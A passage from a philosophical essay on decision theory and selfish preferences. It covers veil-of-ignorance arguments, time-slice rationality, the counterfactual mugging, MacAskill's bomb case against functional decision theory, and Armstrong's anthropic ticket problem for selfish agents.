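The method in the middle row leads to a similar mistake. The method in the bottom row avoids it, and under that method the choosers should maximise the expected average well-being of the people who come to exist. This result is a new defence of Harsanyi's average for cases where the population isn't fixed. It doesn't help an agent that has forgotten its values, because the argument relies on measuring everyone's well-being on one scale. Gustafsson and Mogensen concede that familiar objections to average utilitarianism may count against ideal contractualism as a whole.

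### Who is behind the veil

They would include everyone who actually exists, past, present or future. Some philosophers would also include merely possible people, but such people would help choose principles that never apply to them. They would also have to compare their lives with never having existed, which may not make sense. An agent that tries to forget its values faces a harder version of this question, because it has to decide which values it might have had.

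Which agents it might be can change what the agent does. The agent in L thought it was equally likely to want lollipops or paperclips. If instead nine out of ten of the agents it might be want paperclips, then 20 lollipops are worth 0.1 × 20 = 2 and 2 paperclips are worth 0.9 × 2 × k = 1.8k, so it makes paperclips when k is above about 1.1. Anyone who could add many copies of himself to the agents behind the veil would therefore get more of what he wants.

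Values that are easy to satisfy cause trouble even when the agent is unlikely to hold them. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the agent wants only staples, one resource makes 1,000 staples, and a staple counts for as much as a lollipop. Each resource then yields 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 if spent on staples and less than 1 if spent on lollipops, so the agent should spend everything on staples, even though it almost certainly doesn't want them. One of Ngo's readers objected that such an agent lets itself be mugged by worlds in which it cares a lot about easy things. Counting each agent's best outcome as 1 would keep staples from dominating, but it wouldn't exclude repugnant values, since an agent that wants as much pain as possible also has a best outcome.

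Ngo accepted that his view sometimes requires an agent to give something up, but thought it would be "nuts" to hand everything to a pain-maximiser because pain is easy to produce. He didn't say how this case differs from the paperclip case. The difference may be that the agent dislikes pain but is indifferent to paperclips. Suppose pleasure replaces lollipops, pain replaces paperclips, and you value each unit of pleasure at 1 and each unit of pain at −w. You expect 5.5 × (1 − w) without a trade and 10 × (1 − w) with one. If w is 0, this is Ngo's original case and you gain 4.5 from the trade. If w is 1, you gain nothing, and if w is 2, your expectation falls from −5.5 to −10. So if you mind pain more than you value pleasure, you have a good reason to refuse the trade, and you don't need a special rule against repugnant values.

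He can give this reason only because he still knows what he values. An agent that has forgotten whether it loves or hates pain has to give some weight to both possibilities. It could assign the pain-maximiser a weight of zero, as Harsanyi's theorem permits, but then it would be relying on values it was supposed to have set aside. Christiano's word "mostly" may be important, because an agent that keeps a few firm values, such as a horror of suffering, and forgets the rest can reject the pain-maximiser. But it has to decide which values to keep before it goes behind the veil.

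### Why someone who knows who she is should comply

One critic of veil arguments complained that ethics is supposed to tell me what I should do, but the veil asks us to imagine being disembodied, impersonal spirits. The complaint has some force when the person is selfish. The paperclip lover in L knows that it will get 1 paperclip if it refuses to trade and none if it trades, and refusing doesn't break an agreement if it never made one.

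Behind the veil, a decision to save was good news because the chooser might be in the second generation. Once a member of the first generation knows which generation she is in, deciding to save no longer gives her that good news. If saving leaves her with 1 instead of 5, she has a selfish reason to spend.

Oesterheld offers a selfish reason to comply. If other agents reason as you do, deciding to tilt the weights in your own favour is evidence that they are tilting theirs, and you may lose more from their tilting than you gain from yours. As with the copies of Paul, this argument works only for agents who can expect something in return. It applies to the lollipop and paperclip lovers before they know which world they are in, but works less well for the millionaire.

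Copies have a further reason to care about each other that strangers lack. Kosoy thinks it is always sensible to commit in advance to caring about one's copies, and Paul had the chance to do this before he was duplicated. Ann and Ben, who both want the last seat on the bus, were never one person, so neither can say that an earlier self would have wanted them to share. If Ann gives up the seat because she might have been Ben, she must already think that being Ann doesn't entitle her to it.

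## Letting selfish preferences go on changing

Ann may disagree. She knows she is Ann, she wants the seat, and she may see no reason to care what she would have chosen before she knew who she was. An agent that treats its own earlier preferences the same way will neither freeze nor rewind them. It acts at each moment on what it wants then, even if it remembers wanting something else. The best defence of acting this way is that none of the agent's choices is a mistake, even when together they turn out badly.

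### One decision-maker for each moment

The philosopher Brian Hedden develops this defence in *Time-Slice Rationality* (2015). A time-slice is a person at a single moment, and Hedden argues that, when judging rationality, your relation to your later time-slices is not importantly different from your relation to other people. His first claim, Synchronicity, is that the attitudes you ought to have now don't depend directly on the attitudes you have at other times. His second, Impartiality, is that when you work out what attitudes to have, your beliefs about your own past and future attitudes play the same role as your beliefs about anyone else's.

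One of his arguments uses a case much like Paul's. A machine scans a traveller in New York, vaporizes her body and builds one duplicate in Los Angeles and another in San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either duplicate is the traveller. Hedden thinks we can work out what each duplicate should believe without settling this, because what she should believe depends only on the evidence she has now. If so, what you ought to believe doesn't depend on which earlier person you are identical to.

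The usual objection is that someone whose time-slices disagree can be led into a certain loss. Suppose you think E is 50 per cent likely and H is 75 per cent likely if E is true, but on learning E you will think H only 65 per cent likely. A bookmaker offers you the first two bets below before you learn whether E is true, and the third if you learn that it is. He adds a penny to each bet to tempt you.

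| Bet | E and H | E but not H | Not E |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | +$25 | −$75 | $0 |
| Second | +$5 | +$5 | −$5 |
| Third | −$35 | +$65 | Not offered |
| Total | −$5 | −$5 | −$5 |

Every bet is exactly fair by your beliefs at the time, so the penny is enough to make you accept. You then lose $5 whatever happens. Hedden replies that this is a Prisoner's Dilemma between your earlier and later selves. Each prefers to accept regardless of what the other does, although both would rather that neither accepted. We don't usually call two prisoners irrational for betraying each other, and he thinks we should treat two selves the same way. You probably care about your later self more than one prisoner cares about the other, but Hedden answers that your present preferences should already include this concern.

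That paper is about beliefs, but Hedden (2013), in *Options and Diachronic Tragedy*, applies the idea to choices, including those of people whose preferences change. He uses the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a young Russian nobleman who supports the left but knows that he will support the right by age 60. The nobleman can sign a contract now that will give $50,000 of his future inheritance to the left, and at 60 he can give $50,000 to the right. The two gifts would cancel out. At each age he prefers to make the gift available to him then, whatever he does at the other age, yet at both ages he would rather keep the money than make both gifts. Hedden answers that a person can only make the decisions open to him at the time. If the young man cannot control what he will do at 60, he never had the option of choosing the whole sequence, so we can't blame him for choosing a bad one.

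Paul could get into similar trouble. Suppose that, before the duplication, he can arrange for the bell-city copy to suffer 1 unit of pain and the other copy to be spared 2. He must suffer 0.1 units to make the arrangement, and after the bell, the copy who would suffer can cancel the arrangement by suffering another 0.1. If Paul makes the arrangement and the copy cancels it, they have suffered 0.2 units for nothing. If Paul foresees the cancellation, he won't make the arrangement, so he avoids the wasted pain but still misses the benefit he wanted.

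### Intending and binding

Anthony DiGiovanni uses Hedden's view to argue that rationality does not require dynamic consistency. Schwarz defines dynamic consistency in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* as the principle that a plan is rational to choose in advance if and only if it is rational to carry out. DiGiovanni answers that the self who carries out the plan decides only the last step, and should decide it based on what that self knows. If the steps add up to a loss, two decision-makers produced it, and neither could fully control the result.

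He accepts that if you really can bind your later self, and doing so would prevent a loss, you should do it, and you don't need UDT to see why. But he thinks people often confuse binding themselves with intending to do something. Your intention doesn't oblige your later self to act, just as your support for a social norm doesn't oblige your neighbours to follow it.

People do often carry out unwelcome intentions, but DiGiovanni thinks this is usually because the intention has changed what they want by the time they act. Someone who has worked up the willpower to go to the gym would feel worse about turning back than about exercising, and someone who has promised to keep a secret would feel guilty about telling it. He finds it hard to imagine preparing himself in the same way to leave money in a transparent box.

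A defender of UDT could say that the later self is choosing a policy, and that paying is the policy that makes the most money. DiGiovanni replies that this is true only by the starting probabilities, and the dispute is over whether those should still govern the choice. He allows that it might be worth convincing yourself of UDT in advance. But this doesn't support paying if no earlier self had a reason to do the convincing. It also gives little support to someone who only thinks she has committed herself, because she may make the sacrifice without having earned the reward.

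The counterfactual mugging is an easier case for this view than the bookmaker's bets. Both of the bettor's selves wish they had refused all the bets. The person who refuses to pay Omega after seeing tails keeps $100 and has nothing to regret given her present preferences, so only her earlier self would be disappointed.

Critics of Hedden have mostly attacked Synchronicity. Podgorski (2016) accepts Impartiality but defends requirements on mental processes that take time, such as reasoning. Hedden replies in *Mental Processes and Synchronicity* that such requirements may exist, but only if they derive from more basic ones that apply at a single moment. *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) argues that at least one requirement does span time, the requirement to fill in the details of incomplete plans. Even if that is right, it doesn't oblige anyone to keep a plan after they stop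 wanting its result.

Hedden's side also has to explain why self-defeating sequences of choices look so foolish. Doody describes someone who pays a nickel to swap a banana for an apple and another nickel to swap back. He suggests that we want to be able to tell flattering but believable stories about ourselves, and that such a person has passed up a chance to hide something unflattering. This would explain our embarrassment without showing that consistency over time is a rational requirement.

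Hedden's view permits selfish preferences to change, but it doesn't support selfishness. If your later selves are like other people for the purposes of rationality, you can't be irrational merely for going against what an earlier self wanted. It doesn't follow that you have any special reason to favour the person you are now.

### Caring only about the actual world

An unselfish person can also refuse to pay Omega, as the malaria donor does. One LessWrong contributor values only the real world for its own sake, and sees no reason to act as if he cared about worlds that don't exist. The usual reason for acting that way is that choices should be consistent over time, but he doesn't accept that requirement. Without it, he thinks, paying would mean pretending to have preferences he doesn't have.

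Dai found this position puzzling. If the earlier and later selves care about the same single world, they share the same values and the later self knows more about which world it is, so it's unclear why the earlier self would want to overrule the later one. If the person's values had changed, that would at least explain why the earlier self wanted to do so.

The contributor answered that new information can change your incentives without changing your values. He had in mind Parfit's hitchhiker, in which you are stranded in a desert and a driver will rescue you only if he predicts that you will pay him in town. In the desert you want him to predict that you will pay, but at the cash machine you are already safe and paying only costs you money. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked why you shouldn't just pay, if you would gladly have rigged up a bomb to blow off your arm unless you paid. DiGiovanni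 compares this to asking why your mother, who wants you alive as much as you do, doesn't burn $5 when she meets you both in town and the harmless driver demands it, even though burning the money wouldn't make you any safer.

This answers Dai's puzzle, because the driver responds to your disposition as well as your act, and a disposition can be worth having even when the act it leads to is not worth doing. But it explains only why Paul might ignore a silent world that turned out not to be real. He still has to appeal to his selfishness to ignore the copy in the silent city.

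### The bomb in the left box

The $100 lost to Omega is a small sum, and William MacAskill wanted a case where an agent who follows the earlier viewpoint loses far more. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, he considers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's theory that an agent should choose as if it were settling the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs, including inside a predictor's simulation of the agent.

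You must take one of two open boxes. The left one contains a bomb that will burn you slowly to death if you take that box. The right one is empty and costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor simulated you and put the bomb in the left box only if she predicted that you would take the right one. She errs once in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note explaining that she predicted you would take the right box. You are the last person in the universe, so your choice cannot affect your reputation or anyone else.

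Let V be the value of your life in dollars.

| What you are disposed to do on seeing the bomb | Expected cost before the prediction | Cost once you see the bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Take Left | V ÷ 1 trillion trillion | V |
| Take Right | $100 | $100 |

Before the prediction, being disposed to take Left has the lower expected cost unless you value your life at more than a hundred trillion trillion dollars. MacAskill says functional decision theory therefore recommends taking Left and burning. He thinks this violates Guaranteed Payoffs, his name for a principle that any decision theory should respect: when you are certain what each act will lead to, choose the act with the best result.

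A critic of MacAskill's draft compared someone who objects to Left with a gambler who made an excellent bet, lost at odds of a trillion trillion to one, and then complained that the bet was irrational. The computer scientist Abram Demski told MacAskill that the theory is supposed to do best according to the starting probabilities. MacAskill objected that a person who used to prefer avocado sandwiches but has found he now prefers hummus would then have to order avocado. The reply was that the best policy according to the starting probabilities is to order whichever you turn out to like. This is correct, but it doesn't help with the bomb, where the best policy beforehand does include the terrible act.

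A reader then pointed out that the story leaves open what the simulated person sees. If she sees no bomb, you know from seeing one that the predictor made a mistake, and UDT also recommends Right. If she sees a bomb, you can't tell whether you are the simulation or the real person. A selfish person will reason that if she is the simulation, it will end anyway, so her choice doesn't matter to her, and that if she is real, Left will kill her. So she takes Right. UDT can't represent this reasoning, because its utility function can't refer to "me".

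Another reader replied that the same selfish person, before opening her eyes, would have wanted to commit herself to Left. Taking Right would then seem wise only because she had failed to make a commitment worth making. The first reader answered, and the second agreed, that she had made no commitment and that, given her selfish values, it is now rational for her to take Right.

The second reader had shown only that she would have been glad to bind herself, which DiGiovanni distinguishes from being bound. MacAskill draws a similar distinction between judging acts and judging kinds of agent. It can be best to be the sort of person who takes Left and still be wrong to take Left, just as it can be best to be someone who keeps promises without weighing each one. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, adds that which kind of agent does better depends on whom we compare. Among people already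 facing blackmail who can escape ruin by paying $1, those who pay do better, but people known to refuse may do better overall because fewer blackmailers approach them.

The extreme odds also make the case less informative than it looks. Anyone who saw the bomb should think it much more likely that someone had misled her about the predictor than that she had witnessed such a rare error, and that would be a reason to take Right on any theory. Philosophers still disagree about the underlying question. Bentham's Bulldog renewed the criticism of the theory in *Functional Decision Theory* (2026), and *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026) responded with a version meant to avoid MacAskill's and Schwarz's objections.

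### Counting the other self for a fraction

A selfish agent could also let its concern for its other possible selves shrink without disappearing. In a 2014 comment, Dai asked about such positions between complete indifference and full concern. He was responding to a suggestion that an updating agent could be reinterpreted as one that is indifferent to worlds where it doesn't exist as a conscious observer. He also suggested a utility function with two parts, an other-regarding part that never updates and a self-regarding part that changes with each observation.

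Suppose that after seeing tails, the agent gives the self who saw heads a weight of w and its present self a weight of 1. If the prize is X dollars, paying is worth

0.5 × w × X − 0.5 × 100,

so the agent pays when w × X is greater than 100. For Nesov's prize of $10,000, w only has to be above 0.01. Dai's own example was a prize of $101, for which w has to be above 100/101, or about 0.99. An agent that counts its other self for half would pay in the first case and refuse in the second.

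Before the toss, the agent gave both selves a weight of 1 and wanted to pay for any prize above $100. Its later self pays only if the prize is above 100/w dollars. For prizes between these two amounts, the later self refuses to pay even though the earlier self wanted it to.

| Weight on the self who saw heads | Prize needed before the agent pays | Most that refusing can cost, judged before the toss |
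|---|---|---|
| 1 | Over $100 | $0 |
| 0.99 | Over $101.01 | About $0.51 |
| 0.5 | Over $200 | $50 |
| 0.01 | Over $10,000 | $4,950 |
| 0 | No prize is enough | No limit |

However close w is to 1, some prizes fall in the gap, so the agent still wishes beforehand that w were exactly 1. A partial weight therefore never makes the agent completely reflectively consistent, but it can make the inconsistency so small that it hardly matters.

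Dai's two-part function may explain where w comes from. Someone might spend a tenth of any money she gets on other people, and value a dollar spent on them as much as a dollar spent on herself. After tails, she stops caring about the nine-tenths her heads self would have kept, but still cares about the tenth that would have helped others. Her w is therefore 0.1, and she pays whenever the prize is above $1,000.

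This works only if the two parts stay on the same scale. Suppose the self-regarding part updates in the standard way, rescaling its probabilities to sum to one, while the other-regarding part keeps its starting probabilities. After ten coin tosses, a dollar spent on herself counts for 1, but a dollar spent on others counts for only 1/1,024, the starting probability of that sequence of tosses. Watching coin tosses would make her almost completely selfish. The self-regarding part should therefore drop its concern for other selves without rescaling what remains, as the narrowing agent does.

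### Giving weight to past selves

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, lets a person's values change but doesn't let the latest ones decide everything. He treats a person as a group whose members are her past, present and future selves, with the present self deciding on behalf of the group. She should choose the act a with the highest value of

V(a) = Σ P(s) × [α₁U₁(a, s) + α₂U₂(a, s) + … + αₙUₙ(a, s)], summed over every possible state s.

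P(s) is the probability she now gives to state s, and U₁ to Uₙ are the utility functions of her different selves. The weights α determine how much each self counts and can vary with the state.

Pettigrew finds few rules for setting the weights, and he thinks those few are closer to moral requirements than to rational ones. Equal weights are not required, because they could leave someone alienated from her own decisions. He suggests that people give more weight to the selves they are more strongly connected to, for example through shared memories and beliefs, shared values, or sacrifices by one self that benefit the other.

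The last of these gives past selves a claim on present decisions. Blandine wanted for years to be a musician, and she gave up time with her friends to practise and to study so that she could support herself. Two weeks ago she lost interest in music and decided she wanted to study physics. The philosopher Richard Brandt thought it strange to decide anything by what one wanted ten years ago. But Pettigrew compares Blandine with Roshni, whose late grandmother gave up her own interests to educate her and hoped she would go to university. It seems reasonable for Roshni to give this hope some weight. Blandine's earlier selves also made sacrifices, and she wouldn't have got her place to study physics without those sacrifices.

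One might object that the grandmother died with her hopes intact, whereas Blandine abandoned hers. Pettigrew answers that each of Blandine's past selves also kept its values for as long as it existed. He also defends what he calls the Beneficiary Principle, under which a self that has justly benefited from certain sacrifices by past selves should give their preferences some weight. He and Hedden both compare earlier selves to other people. Hedden concludes that rationality doesn't require us to agree with them, which is compatible with Pettigrew's conclusion that we may owe them something, as we might owe a benefactor.

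Pettigrew's method can restore some of Paul's concern for the other copy. The swap in which the bell-city copy suffers 1 unit and the other is spared 2 was worth +1 to Paul before the duplication, +0.5 at 7:30 and −1 after the bell. If the copy who has heard the bell weights these three selves equally, the swap is worth about +0.17 and he accepts. If he gives half the weight to his present self and a quarter to each of the others, it is worth −0.125 and he refuses. As long as the two earlier selves have equal weight, he accepts only if his present self has less than 3/7 of the total. At 7:30 he would have accepted however he weighted his selves up to then, so the method doesn't guarantee that he will do what he earlier wanted.

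Pettigrew's method gives no reason to pay Omega, because it averages the utilities of different selves but uses only the present self's probabilities. Once someone has seen tails, the $10,000 adds nothing to the average, however much weight she gives to the self who wanted to pay. The method can reduce the loss of concern for people who exist, but not the loss of concern for worlds that turned out not to be real.

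### Whether an agent would stay this way

The main objection to letting selfish preferences go on changing is that an agent able to modify itself would soon stop them from changing. It would rewrite itself to pay, like the updating agent that hears of Omega's deal before the coin toss.

Defenders can accept this. Modifying oneself is an act like any other, so the agent should do it when the expected benefit, judged by its present values, exceeds the cost. Suppose the modification costs $50 and pays off only if the agent later meets Omega. Since a meeting is worth $4,950 beforehand, the agent should modify itself only if the chance of a meeting is above about 1 per cent. An agent that already gives its other self a weight of 0.99 has even less to gain. It can lose at most about 51 cents over a single $100 demand, so it would need to expect about a hundred such demands before a $50 modification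 was worth buying.

More than money is at stake. In the discussion of the bomb, the second reader suggested that the selfish person could at least adopt UDT from then on, with a utility function that counts only people who had failed to commit themselves and then seen the bomb. The first reader replied that this would replace her ordinary selfishness with a different and perhaps alien kind, and that she might reasonably want to think about it for much longer before making it permanent. A human being also couldn't make such a commitment truly binding without technology that doesn't yet exist.

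There may also be simpler changes than a new decision theory. Schwarz says that if he were designing a successful agent for a world like ours, he would build a causal decision theorist who cares what happens to others. In his example, a prisoner and her clone each get 1 year if both stay silent and 5 years if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets 10 years. A selfish causal agent confesses. If she cares about her clone's sentence as much as her own, silence is never worse for her, and it is better if the clone also stays silent, because they then serve 2 years in total instead of 10. But caring about others wouldn't make her pay Omega, because a causal agent who has seen tails still thinks that paying won't get anyone the prize.

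These replies don't show that an agent's preferences would go on changing if it could alter itself safely and at almost no cost. Such an agent would have a reason to alter itself before its next observation, even if only a few cents depended on it.

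## Whether selfishness can be written as a utility function over worlds

A selfish agent that fixes its preferences before its next observation has to specify whom they favour, either with a description or with a pointer that it follows once. Even if its utility function identifies one person unambiguously, the agent must still assign a utility to every world that might have been real, including worlds where that person never exists. Everyday selfishness doesn't determine the utilities of those worlds, yet they can change what the agent does in a world where it exists.

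### A ticket that pays on tails

Stuart Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, illustrates this with a coin toss. In an otherwise empty world, a machine tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the machine creates one person; if it lands tails, the machine creates two identical people in separate rooms that look the same. Nobody knows how the coin landed or whether anyone else exists. The machine then offers each person a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed tails. Everyone values each dollar equally, and the machine has no feelings, so an altruist needn't worry about its losses. What is the most a person should pay for the ticket?

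One could try to answer by finding the probability of tails, but philosophers disagree about what it is. Some say 1/2, because the coin is fair and somebody would have woken up in a room either way. Others say 2/3, because two of the three people who might be asking the question are in the tails world.

Armstrong's anthropic decision theory avoids this dispute. It handles anthropic reasoning, which is reasoning from the fact that one exists, without assigning any probability to being one person or another. The agent gives the coin its ordinary even odds and works out what each policy would lead to. It treats its choice as linked to another agent's if the link is self-confirming, meaning that two agents who believe in the link will act in a way that makes it true. Two identical people who believe they will choose alike do so, whereas if both believed they would choose differently, they would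 still reason in the same way and the belief would be false. Armstrong regards the theory as a version of UDT for such problems.

Let x be the price of the ticket. A total utilitarian adds up everyone's welfare, so she counts the tails world twice:

0.5 × (−x) + 0.5 × 2(1 − x) = 1 − 1.5x.

This is zero at x = 2/3, so she pays up to about 67 cents. An agent that cares only about some cause, and would give it all its winnings, has the same price, because the cause receives the profit from both tickets. An average utilitarian divides the tails total by two:

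0.5 × (−x) + 0.5 × (1 − x) = 0.5 − x.

Her limit is 50 cents if the world is otherwise empty. If she also counts n bystanders who buy no tickets, her limit becomes (2 + 2n)/(4 + 3n) dollars. That is about 57 cents with one bystander and 65 cents with ten, and it approaches 67 cents as n grows.

These agents can settle on a price without knowing which person they are. The total utilitarians in the two rooms rank the possible worlds identically.

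### What a selfish person should pay

Armstrong first assigned selfish agents the same price as average utilitarians, 1/2. If everyone in the tails world receives a dollar, a selfish person and an average utilitarian there are each better off by 1, while a total utilitarian is better off by 2. Selfish people and average utilitarians therefore seem to have the same stakes in every world, so Armstrong concluded that they should make the same choice.

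The LessWrong contributor who writes as Beluga (2014) disagreed in *Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents*. Beluga looked for an adviser who existed before the coin toss and could judge the bet from outside. A benevolent creator could do this for utilitarians by building the best price into them, but it can't share the goals of selfish people, because those goals conflict. So Beluga imagined a gnome in each of two rooms. When a human appears in a gnome's room, the gnome adopts that human's goals. On heads, one room stays empty, and neither gnome knows which.

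Before the toss, each gnome faces four equally likely situations, because the coin may land either way and the gnome may be in either room. A human appears in three of them, and two of those three are tails. The advice "buy at x" is therefore worth

0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × (−x) + 0.5 × (1 − x) = 0.5 − 0.75x

to the gnome. This is zero at x = 2/3. Beluga saw no reason for a selfish human to reject this advice, since the gnome wants what the human wants and has only done some ordinary updating.

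Armstrong replied that the answer came from the one gnome who never meets a human. Without that gnome, the price goes back to 1/2. If that gnome instead hates the human in the other room, the human's loss on heads becomes its gain, and the gnomes will recommend any price below $1. Beluga answered that you should take a gnome's advice only if it shares your goals when you exist and is indifferent to everything when you don't. This saves the argument, but it also shows that the argument assumes a selfish person who already doesn't care about worlds without him.

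### The value of a world without oneself

Call the two possible people Jack and Roger, and suppose that on heads the machine is equally likely to create either. The possible worlds are heads with only Jack, heads with only Roger, and tails with both. The table shows how much Jack values each world if everyone buys the ticket.

| Jack's values | Heads, only Jack (1/4) | Heads, only Roger (1/4) | Tails, both (1/2) | Highest price |
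|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarian | −x | −x | 2 − 2x | 2/3 |
| Average utilitarian | −x | −x | 1 − x | 1/2 |
| Selfish, indifferent to worlds without Jack | −x | 0 | 1 − x | 2/3 |
| Selfish, values Roger if there is no Jack | −x | −x | 1 − x | 1/2 |
| Total utilitarian, but only in worlds with Jack | −x | 0 | 2 − 2x | 4/5 |

The two selfish rows differ only in the world where Jack doesn't exist. Armstrong had shown only that a selfish person and an average utilitarian are equally well off in any world that contains them both, but the price also depends on the world without Jack.

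The last row comes from lackofcheese, a commenter on Beluga's post, who used it to explain why a gnome who sees a human and then calculates for a total utilitarian gets a price of 4/5, not 2/3. The commenter pointed out that 4/5 is the correct price for someone who cares about everybody's money, but only in worlds where he exists. A real total utilitarian also cares what happens in worlds where she doesn't exist, so she shouldn't take that gnome's advice. The value of worlds without oneself can therefore change an altruist's price as well as an egoist's.

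Jack could also care partly about Roger. If he counts Roger's loss in the world without Jack at a fraction s of its full value, the most he will pay is 2/(3 + s) dollars. This price falls smoothly from about 67 cents when s is 0 to 50 cents when s is 1, and is about 57 cents when s is 1/2.

Armstrong's second argument for 1/2 treats a selfish person as halfway between a total utilitarian and someone who hates the other person. On tails, the hater's own profit and his dislike of the other's profit cancel out, so the average of the two attitudes is one's own profit. But we also have to decide what the hater wants in worlds where he doesn't exist. If he dislikes a loss in any heads world, whoever is in it, the mixture gives 1/2. If he is pleased when Roger loses money in a world without Jack, his gains and losses cancel out at every price, and the mixture gives 2/3. So Armstrong gets 1/2 only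 by giving the hater the values the argument is meant to support.

The same question arises in the counterfactual mugging. *SUDT*, a LessWrong post on a simplified form of UDT, describes a version in which heads has probability 1/1,000. Omega tells you that the coin landed heads. You can secure a wonderful future in the heads world, but if you are disposed to do so, Omega will have destroyed humanity in the tails world. An agent that cares about everyone equally in all worlds gives up the heads world. One reader proposed splitting each outcome into a version that includes the chooser and a version that doesn't, and giving the same value to every outcome without the chooser. An agent with these values saves the heads world without updating, because the tails world adds the same amount to the value of both options.

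The post's author agreed that this trick exactly imitates updating in the mugging, but had two reasons for not adopting it. First, if he were only a hypothetical person whose choices still affected the real world, he thought he would still care what happened there. Second, when a person's choice affects whether he exists, a utility function over worlds must assign a value to the worlds without him, and that value affects which choice is best. Updating doesn't assign those worlds a value.

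For example, suppose one policy guarantees that Jack will exist with a welfare of 5, while another gives him an even chance of existing with a welfare of 12. If a world without him has the value C, the second policy is worth 6 + 0.5C, which is more than 5 whenever C is above −2. In the ticket problem, C would add the same amount to buying and refusing, so Jack can set it to zero. He can't do this when his choice affects whether he exists, and his wish to be well off doesn't determine C.

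### Armstrong's proposal of 2014

In October 2014 Armstrong accepted that the argument for 2/3 was sound for one kind of selfish person. He also thought the gnomes were unnecessary, because Jack can say that he doesn't care about worlds without Jack. But Armstrong defended 1/2 for another kind of selfish person. The people in the ticket problem are exact duplicates, and "Jack" and "Roger" are only labels. If someone told you that your friend had never existed and that the person you knew was a perfect copy of him, you would hardly treat that person differently. A selfish person might likewise see no real difference between existing on heads himself and having an identical person exist instead.

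Armstrong concluded that both are legitimate forms of selfishness. Ordinary selfishness means valuing the future person who continues your life, but it was formed in a world where everyone has exactly one such continuation, so it is only part of a utility function. The two selfish rows in the table extend it to cases where people can be duplicated or fail to exist, and they give the same answer in every ordinary case. In his view, arguing about which extension is correct is pointless.

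In the later paper, Armstrong calls these agents physically selfish and psychologically selfish. The first kind cares about one physically continuous person. The second also cares about a psychologically identical person in a world where the physically continuous one is missing. In 2014 he suggested that other views of personal identity can become utility functions in the same way. Someone who thinks being duplicated is as bad as death can rank worlds accordingly. An old woman who remembers being a lawyer but has forgotten her student days may value the lawyer and not the student, although the student valued both. This is merely untidy as a pattern of concern, but it would be awkward as a theory of identity, because if the old woman is the lawyer and the lawyer is the student, the old woman should also be the student.

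Some readers thought Armstrong had given up too quickly. One compared the dispute to two early humans who agree that sparrows, crows and pigeons are birds, but disagree about whether a penguin is one. Their disagreement doesn't show that there is no best answer. This is a fair objection to the claim that arguing is pointless, but it doesn't supply the best answer for selfishness. Anyone who thinks there is one would have to find a reason for it outside the ordinary cases.

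Another reader asked what happens if a world without you contains two people who resemble you equally, or nobody who resembles you at all. The rule "value whoever is most like me" covers neither case, so the psychologically selfish agent must also choose how much to value each of these worlds. Beluga suggested that an egoist could instead care about people who share a past with him. In the counterfactual mugging, the person who sees heads and the person who sees tails both come from the same earlier self, so an egoist may care about both, and one who does pays Omega. Jack and Roger have no shared past in the ticket problem, so the same egoist feels no connection to the person who might have been in his room instead.

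### Learning which room one is in

Both of Armstrong's selfish functions are consistent as long as the agent keeps to one of them, but the agent becomes inconsistent if its values change with its information. Dai showed this with a question about Armstrong's *Anthropic Decision Theory IV* (2011), which had treated selfish and average-utilitarian agents together. In Dai's version, the person created on heads is always in Room 1, and the ticket now pays $1 on heads. Dai asked what a selfish agent should pay for the ticket after learning that she is in Room 1.

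Armstrong conceded that telling her the room number changes her utility as well as her information. Before she learns the number, she considers a policy of buying if she is in Room 1. On heads she gains 1 − x. On tails she has an even chance of being in Room 2, where she pays nothing, so she expects to lose only x/2. Once she knows she is in Room 1, the person in Room 2 no longer counts, so on tails she expects to lose x.

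| When she considers buying | Value on heads | Value on tails | Highest price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before learning her room | 1 − x | −x/2 | 2/3 |
| After learning she is in Room 1 | 1 − x | −x | 1/2 |

If the ticket costs 60 cents, she would commit beforehand to buying it but refuse it afterwards. Armstrong noted that if she breaks her earlier commitments, others may be able to take money from her.

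The opposite change can occur with the original ticket. lackofcheese described a selfish person who averages over all the people he might be, given what he knows. Before he learns his name, his highest price for the ticket that pays on tails is 1/2. If he learns that he is Jack, he stops counting the world with only Roger, and his price rises to 2/3. It rises by the same amount if he learns that he is Roger. He can foresee this rise, so a dealer can exploit it. The dealer pays him 55 cents for a promise to pay $1 on tails, tells him his name, and then sells him a ticket with the same payout for 65 cents, so he loses 10 cents however the coin landed.

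Armstrong answered that this person has no utility function over worlds. He uses the values in the fourth row of the earlier table before he hears his name and those in the third row afterwards. Someone who consistently had the fourth row's values would keep his price of 1/2 after learning that he was Jack, because he would still care about Roger in the world without Jack.

Dai also doubted that averaging over the people one might be works even in everyday cases. Suppose we toss a coin, tell 99 people truthfully how it landed, and tell one more person the opposite. A person who hears "heads" should be willing to pay nearly 99 cents for a ticket that pays $1 on heads. But if he averages only over the people who heard "heads", he will pay at most 50 cents, because at a price of x dollars each of them gains 1 − x in the heads world and the only one in the tails world loses x. Dai added that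 in an infinite universe, where someone hears every possible report, such an agent would never change its betting odds.

Armstrong first replied that one should average over all 100 people, which does give 99 cents. When Dai pointed out that Armstrong's rule for selfish agents averaged over a smaller group, Armstrong said that the agent must also account for how much more likely he is to hear "heads" in the heads world. Both of Armstrong's later definitions give the right result here because all 100 people exist however the coin lands. Each can care about himself in both worlds and doesn't have to assign a value to a world where he doesn't exist.

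The physically selfish agent also answers Dai's question about Room 1 consistently, paying up to 50 cents both before and after she learns her room. She already gave no weight to the heads world without her, so heads and tails matter equally to her once she considers only the cases in which she is in Room 1. This is an advantage over the averaging agent, but she still faces Paul's conflict. Once she knows her room, she will no longer agree to give up $1 on tails so that the person in the other room gets $2.

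This conflict doesn't show in the ticket problem because everyone there is in the same position. Jack's function and Roger's function rank the worlds differently, but both give the same price, so a person who doesn't know which function is his can still choose. Armstrong's derivation for selfish agents relies on this symmetry. It needs an extra principle that his derivations for other agents don't, which is that agents should make the same choice in situations with the same possible joint choices and the same payoff for each agent. He thinks selfish people could see this principle as a deal that all of them would want everyone to follow. Such a deal won't cover cases where only one person has anything to give.

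### Trying to do without the extra number

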